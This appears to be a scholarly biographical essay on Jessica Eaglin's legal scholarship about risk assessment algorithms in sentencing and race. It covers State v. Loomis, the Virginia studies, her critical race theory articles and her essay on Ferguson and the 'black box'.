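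Slobogin and Eaglin agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Eaglin quotes an earlier article in which Slobogin wrote that the degree of risk needed to justify intervention is a question for laypeople and legal decision-makers, "not clinical experts". That is very close to her position on cut-offs. His requirement of fit also covers part of her complaint that tools answer the wrong question. They disagreed about what to do with a tool that fails. Slobogin would improve or reject that particular tool, while by 2019 Eaglin thought the search for a better one distracted people from poverty and policing.

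Slobogin's strongest point is the comparison with judges. A judge without a risk score may still guess at a defendant's future, perhaps with more prejudice and less consistency. Eaglin calls the question "compared to what" part of the same faith in technology. That dismisses the question too quickly, but she does offer alternatives. Guidelines could describe in words what makes an offender more or less blameworthy, or tell judges which purpose of punishment to pursue. Judges would still guess under either approach, but their guesses might matter less.

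In Virginia, court staff completed an eleven-factor worksheet for certain drug and property offences, and the state recommended an alternative to prison for people who scored as low-risk. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan studied the system in the late 2010s and reported in *Judging Risk* (2020) that judges used the tool very unevenly. Some gave it considerable weight, others largely ignored it, and practice differed from one court to another. The findings describe Virginia at that time, but they complicate both the hope that such tools will make sentencing consistent and the fear that they will replace judges' judgement.

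Eaglin cites more troubling results from an early draft of another Virginia study, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. They found that the tools had not reduced incarceration overall, and that sentences were 29% to 46% longer for people who did not qualify as low-risk. Eaglin did not have this kind of evidence in 2013, when she predicted that leniency for some would come with harsher treatment for others.

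### *Loomis* and the courts

The leading case on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when he explained the sentence, which was the maximum. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process. He could not check the score because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, and the score described people like him rather than him individually. He also objected that the tool took account of his gender.

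The court ruled against him on every point but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning that the weights are secret, that the predictions are based on group data and that researchers have questioned the tool's treatment of minorities in some studies. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's "lack of understanding" of COMPAS a significant problem.

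In 2019 Eaglin saw the ruling as an example of judges' deference to technical accuracy. She noted that Loomis objected to the tool even if it was accurate, but the court still relied on the benefits of better prediction. She found the same emphasis in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), in which the Indiana Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider risk scores when sentencing a man for receiving stolen goods.

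Her later view of the courts was more favourable. In *Population-Based Sentencing*, Eaglin (2021) placed risk tools and the federal guidelines in a longer campaign to make judges base sentences on general descriptions of crimes and offenders instead of on the individual defendant. In her account, courts responded by extending individual rights into sentencing where they had not applied before, and by making procedural rules that left judges free to pass moral judgement on each defendant.

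*United States v. Booker* (2005) illustrates the first response. The Supreme Court held that the right to a jury applied to facts that raised a sentence under binding federal guidelines, and it made the guidelines advisory. *Loomis* illustrates the second. The Wisconsin court told judges to keep deciding for themselves. It did not inspect the data behind COMPAS, choose a definition of recidivism or set a cut-off. This approach frustrates policymakers who adopt a tool to change sentences and disappoints scholars who want courts to regulate the tools.

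In 2017 Eaglin had wanted governments to supervise almost every step of a tool's construction. She now thought the courts' reluctance to manage the tools might be useful, though it could also do damage. If judges declined to make population-based sentencing work smoothly, they and its opponents might together create room for deeper changes to criminal law. The rule made no difference to Loomis, however. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand.

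## The move to Cornell and the work on race and algorithms, 2021 to 2026

Eaglin left Indiana for Cornell Law School in Ithaca, New York, in 2023. The ScholarLink profile *Dr. Jessica Eaglin* gives 1 July as her start date. She had already presented a draft of *Racializing Algorithms* to the Cornell faculty, and her author note in the published version still lists her at Indiana. At Cornell she has taught a Race & Technology Colloquium. She discussed her essay *Opening the Black Box* (2025) with the 2025 class and thanks those students in the essay.

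Eaglin's earlier articles treated racial disparity as one of several faults in risk assessment tools. From 2021 she concentrated on how law and technology shape what people think race is, drawing on critical race theory. This body of scholarship, which minority legal scholars began in the 1970s and 1980s, is about how law helps create and maintain racial inequality. Its scholars regard race as a social category that people and institutions keep remaking, not a biological fact, and they doubt that a law is neutral just because it never mentions race.

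### A visitor who does not know what race is

*When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame* (Eaglin, 2021) begins with a story in which a green, translucent alien with three eyes floats into Eaglin's office after class and asks what she studies. She says that the United States has 2.3 million people behind bars, 60% of them Black and Brown. The alien, AJ, has no idea what this means, and she struggles to explain it. She wonders whether AJ has come to take away all the Black people, as the aliens offer to do in "The Space Traders", a story by the law professor Derrick Bell. AJ laughs and asks how it could do that when it does not know what a Black person is.

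AJ also asks whether technology can make race disappear. Supporters of risk tools hope for something like this when they remove race from the inputs and give judges a standard score. Eaglin says technology can't do this, because people design and use the tools in a society that race has already shaped.

Eaglin thinks legal scholars often miss this because they take an approach she calls "techno-correctionist". They ask how to make a tool fair or transparent and how the law should regulate it, but not how the law helped create the problem. She cites Ifeoma Ajunwa's work on automated hiring as a better approach. American employment law lets employers reject applicants for poor "cultural fit", and courts defer heavily to employers in discrimination cases. A company could therefore remove every bias from its software and still hire in a biased way without breaking the law.

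Technology can also affect race. Police departments often use algorithms to draw the boundaries of their districts and treat this as a matter of efficiency. Monica Bell, another law professor, argues that when these boundaries follow segregated neighbourhoods, they influence how officers police each area, and this policing helps keep the neighbourhoods segregated. She suggests drawing the districts to reduce segregation instead.

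This is a good example of Eaglin's claim that race and technology are "co-productive", meaning that each shapes the other. It is also easier to test than her own account of how sentencing technology changed ideas of punishment, because a city could redraw its districts and see what happened. But the city might well redraw them using an algorithm with a different goal, so in practice it can be hard to separate correcting a technology from changing the values behind it.

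Eaglin similarly argued in *To "Defund" the Police* (2021) that people who used the slogan meant different reforms by it, only some of which addressed the structural disadvantages of Black people. She soon applied the same kind of analysis to the debate about risk tools.

### Three assumptions about race

In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin divides legal scholars into two loose groups. Some think the United States simply imprisons too many people, and hope a well-designed algorithmic tool can identify whom to release. Others think criminal law has become a way of governing poor and Black people, and many of them want to abolish such tools. She believes both groups treat race as something that exists before the law acts on it.

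The history of forced sterilisation helps explain her objection. In the 1930s its defenders wanted to purify the white race, but from the 1960s they justified it by the supposed social failings of Black people. The same practice rested on different beliefs about race. Eaglin identifies three such beliefs that support risk tools now.

One is that people cannot overcome racism without help from something nonhuman. Eaglin's main example is *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) by Sandra Mayson, a law professor. Mayson accepts that any method of predicting crime will reproduce the inequalities of the society it draws on. But she argues that judges will make predictions anyway and that their prejudices may make those predictions worse, so she prefers algorithmic tools. Her evidence includes a 2014 study by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, which found that Black defendants in federal courts were 1.75 times as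 likely as similar white defendants to face a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence.

Eaglin replies that such studies do not prove that individual prejudice causes the gap, and she notes that Rehavi and Starr were cautious about this. She also thinks that treating machines as the only way around racism makes race look like a force of nature instead of something people do. Other reforms then seem less promising, such as community bail funds or spending on institutions that care for people instead of punishing them.

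Mayson's argument depends only on judges being biased now and a tool being less so. Someone could believe both without such a bleak view of people, and could even expect prejudice to fade within a generation. Eaglin is more convincing about the options that Mayson compares. If the only choice is between a judge with a score and a judge without one, the judge with a score may well be better, but a state could also change bail law or stop jailing people for minor offences. In 2019 Eaglin had dismissed the question "compared to what" as part of a faith in technology. Here she answers it better, by arguing that the usual comparison leaves too much out.

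Eaglin also challenges the assumption that the tools cost very little, pointing out that taxpayers have paid for them, directly or indirectly, since the 1960s. Congress created the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration in 1968 to fund state and local agencies. Its budget grew from $60 million in its first year to more than $1 billion at its peak. Most of the money went to the police, but some paid for sentencing guidelines and databases of criminal records. From 1995 another federal programme paid states to automate those records, and by 2002 courts across the country were working to put their records online. Developers can now get arrest data cheaply because governments spent decades collecting it.

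Another drawback, in her view, is the change in ideas about rehabilitation, racial justice and danger that she described in 2019. She thinks people overlook all these drawbacks because they see spending on a cure for racial bias as morally right. As in 2013, she fears that the scores strengthen the association of Black people with crime. She says the few people the tools identify as deserving release tend to be those society thinks of as white, and she calls this a new kind of white privilege.

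The history of federal funding is useful, but it does not show what a risk tool costs. Police and courts would keep records anyway, and Eaglin gives no figure for building or running a tool to compare with the cost of prison. Her explanation of why people ignore the expense is also speculative. She cites research showing that in 2016 most Americans still saw racism mainly as a problem between individuals, which fits her account but does not concern budgets. She acknowledges other explanations, and one is that a checklist costs so much less than a prison that few politicians would bother to campaign against it.

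The last assumption is that race is fixed. Eaglin finds it on both sides of a debate about whether designers should use race as an input. No tool in use when she wrote did so. Some scholars think the Constitution requires designers to leave race out, because the state should not punish people for something they cannot change. Others argue that this does not work. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie studied data on defendants awaiting trial in New York City and found that every commonly used input was correlated with race.

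If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, Black defendants will have more past arrests and will also be more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same record. A statistical model that leaves out race will attribute part of this difference to past arrests and give them too much weight. That raises the scores of people with records, who are disproportionately Black. To correct this error, Yang and Dobbie would include race when calculating the weights but leave it out when scoring each defendant. Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, proposes different cut-offs for different racial groups, though he warns that courts might well strike them down.

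Eaglin takes neither side and objects to the reasons both give. One camp excludes race because nobody can change it, and the other includes it because anyone can supposedly observe it. But someone has to assign each person to a category, and it is often not that person. A tool that used race would give this power to officials, companies and the workers who label data. She also fears that people who accept race as permanent will see the inequality that goes with it as permanent too.

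Who assigns racial labels deserves more attention than it usually gets. But people can record race without believing it is natural, and Eaglin's own proposals depend on such records. In 2015 she wanted local officials to track racial gaps in their jails, and in 2017 she wanted developers to publish the racial breakdown of their risk categories. Both require someone to sort people into racial groups. Her argument is a good reason to remember where the categories come from, but a weaker reason to avoid using them.

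She also wrote in a footnote that the term "colorblind" needed more thought, and she returned to it a year later in *On “Color-blind” and the Algorithm* (Eaglin, 2024). In that paper, the alien AJ comes back in a body like Eaglin's, with brown skin and tightly coiled hair but blue light where its eyes should be. AJ asks why it matters whether an algorithm "knows" race when every human does. Eaglin says that scholars often discuss the question in terms of colour-blindness, and AJ objects to the term. AJ argues that race means more than skin colour, that an algorithm is not blind to race because it can infer it from other information, and that even people who cannot see know what race is.

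Eaglin writes "color-blind" with a hyphen to keep its two parts visible. She uses the alien, AJ, to make a familiar idea look strange. She notes that this is harder now that AJ looks human, because she may forget that AJ does not share her assumptions.

### The missing remedy

Eaglin admits that *Racializing Algorithms* may leave a reader who wants a legal fix "unsatisfied". It offers little help to a judge deciding whether to detain someone or a legislator voting on a bill to require risk scores. She answers that the demand for a fix is part of the problem. Law review articles usually end with a policy proposal, but a state could repair or abolish its tools without changing any of the beliefs she describes. Its officials might scrap one risk score and buy another because they still believe that only a machine can correct biased judges.

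Eaglin wants scholars who favour abolition to explain what would replace the tools and to show that the alternative does not depend on the same assumptions about race. She wants those who prefer regulation to explain how these assumptions stop lawmakers from adopting better rules. Mainstream lawyers may dismiss the first group as utopian, while the second may make a bad practice look more legitimate. Eaglin accepts both risks and compares the problem to Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument about civil rights. Crenshaw, one of the best-known critical race theorists, thought that the language of rights was neither good nor bad in itself, and that Black people could use it to bring about political change.

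Eaglin then criticises her own earlier work. If she rewrote *Against Neorehabilitation*, she would explain how racism had helped to change the idea of rehabilitation. She would keep many of the proposals in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017), but add that lawmakers cannot pursue them properly without confronting the belief that an algorithm is something other than a human practice. Those proposals partly answer the complaint that she offers no remedy, since they give legislatures advice she still supports. She is therefore also closer to the people who want to repair the tools than her criticism suggests.

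*Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a review essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, offers a more definite remedy. It discusses law professor Mario Barnes's imagined rewrite of the Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death penalty case. The real decision restricted the use of statistics to prove racial discrimination. People who challenge a law must show that the state chose it because of its racial effects, not merely in spite of them. A state that adopts a risk tool can almost always say it was trying to reduce racial disparities.

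Under Barnes's version, a history of explicit discrimination and a current statistical disparity would together create a presumption of discrimination. The state would then have to justify its tool, and a court could cancel a detention order that relied on a biased score. The reviewer reads Eaglin's work as implying that courts should not focus on intent at all. The reviewer is "very sympathetic" to that view but considers a broader definition of intent a useful, if incomplete, start.

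A partial remedy would help a person in jail more than a change in legal scholarship would. But Barnes's remedy would require the Supreme Court to abandon precedent, which may be no easier than changing how people think about race. People could at least tell whether the Court had done so. Eaglin writes that it would be "enough" for a new kind of scholarship to challenge people's complacency, but she does not explain how anyone could tell whether it had worked.

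### Ferguson and the black box

On 9 August 2014, a police officer, Darren Wilson, shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri. Protests followed across the country. In *Opening the Black Box*, written for the tenth anniversary of the shooting, Eaglin asks why criticism of algorithms in criminal law grew so much in the following years, even though officials had used such tools since the 1920s.

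Other scholars point to growing concern about mass incarceration, or about secret algorithms in general, but Eaglin thinks these explanations are incomplete. Companies were also using algorithms to judge borrowers and job applicants, and critics had found racial problems there too, but the public paid less attention. People who objected to secrecy often mentioned race, even though they did not need to in order to make their case.

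She uses the three parts of the phrase "black box" to describe what changed. A black box can be a device, such as a flight recorder. She argues that seeing the police use tear gas, tasers and armoured vehicles against protesters in Ferguson weakened the common assumption that new police technology means progress. "Black" stands for race. Justice Department investigators found that Black residents of Ferguson were likely to get harsher treatment at every stage, from police stops to the municipal court. Findings like this drew attention to the whole system instead of the prejudices of one officer.

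The "box" is a cell. The investigators also found that the court put revenue ahead of public safety and used arrest warrants to make people pay fines. Black people accounted for 96% of known arrests made only because of an outstanding municipal warrant. Eaglin was writing about jails and court debts at the time. In 2024 Ferguson agreed to pay $4.5 million to settle claims that it had illegally jailed thousands of people who could not pay.

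Eaglin says she is not making a causal claim, and that the protests "opened important doors" for a debate that had already begun. The dates support her caution. Holder criticised risk scores at sentencing eight days before Brown's death, and Starr's newspaper article appeared the day after it, so the protests cannot have started the criticism, though they may have helped it spread.

Most of her evidence for this is that public attitudes to policing, race and algorithms changed in the same years. She also cites Anita Allen and Christopher Muhawe, who write that the Black Lives Matter movement pushed privacy advocates to take harms to minorities more seriously. This is more direct, but it concerns a different field. The argument is weakest where it connects police equipment to risk scores, because someone can be alarmed by armoured police vehicles and still trust the scores. The ProPublica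 investigation and the *Loomis* decision, both in 2016, might have attracted wide attention even without Ferguson.

Eaglin worries that the debate is becoming stale. Legal scholars tend to study tasers, algorithms and electronic monitors one at a time, looking for what makes each exceptional. Grassroots activists are more likely to see them as related, and she thinks scholars should learn from this. In her view, the technologies may all make existing social arrangements seem normal. For example, a county might stop using risk scores and put the same defendants on ankle monitors instead. Scholars who studied only the scores would count this as a success, though the defendants might notice little improvement.

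Studying technologies together has a drawback. Some of Eaglin's best evidence in 2017 came from the details of particular tools, such as an arrest count that conflicted with Indiana's rule on acquittals. She would probably have missed it if she had worked from a general theory of technology. She cites two legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, who consider studies of single technologies useful but potentially incomplete. Eaglin leaves open what rules covering several technologies would look like, but suggests comparing the harms those technologies cause. She also points to scholars who have begun to study the government's algorithms alongside those of private companies.
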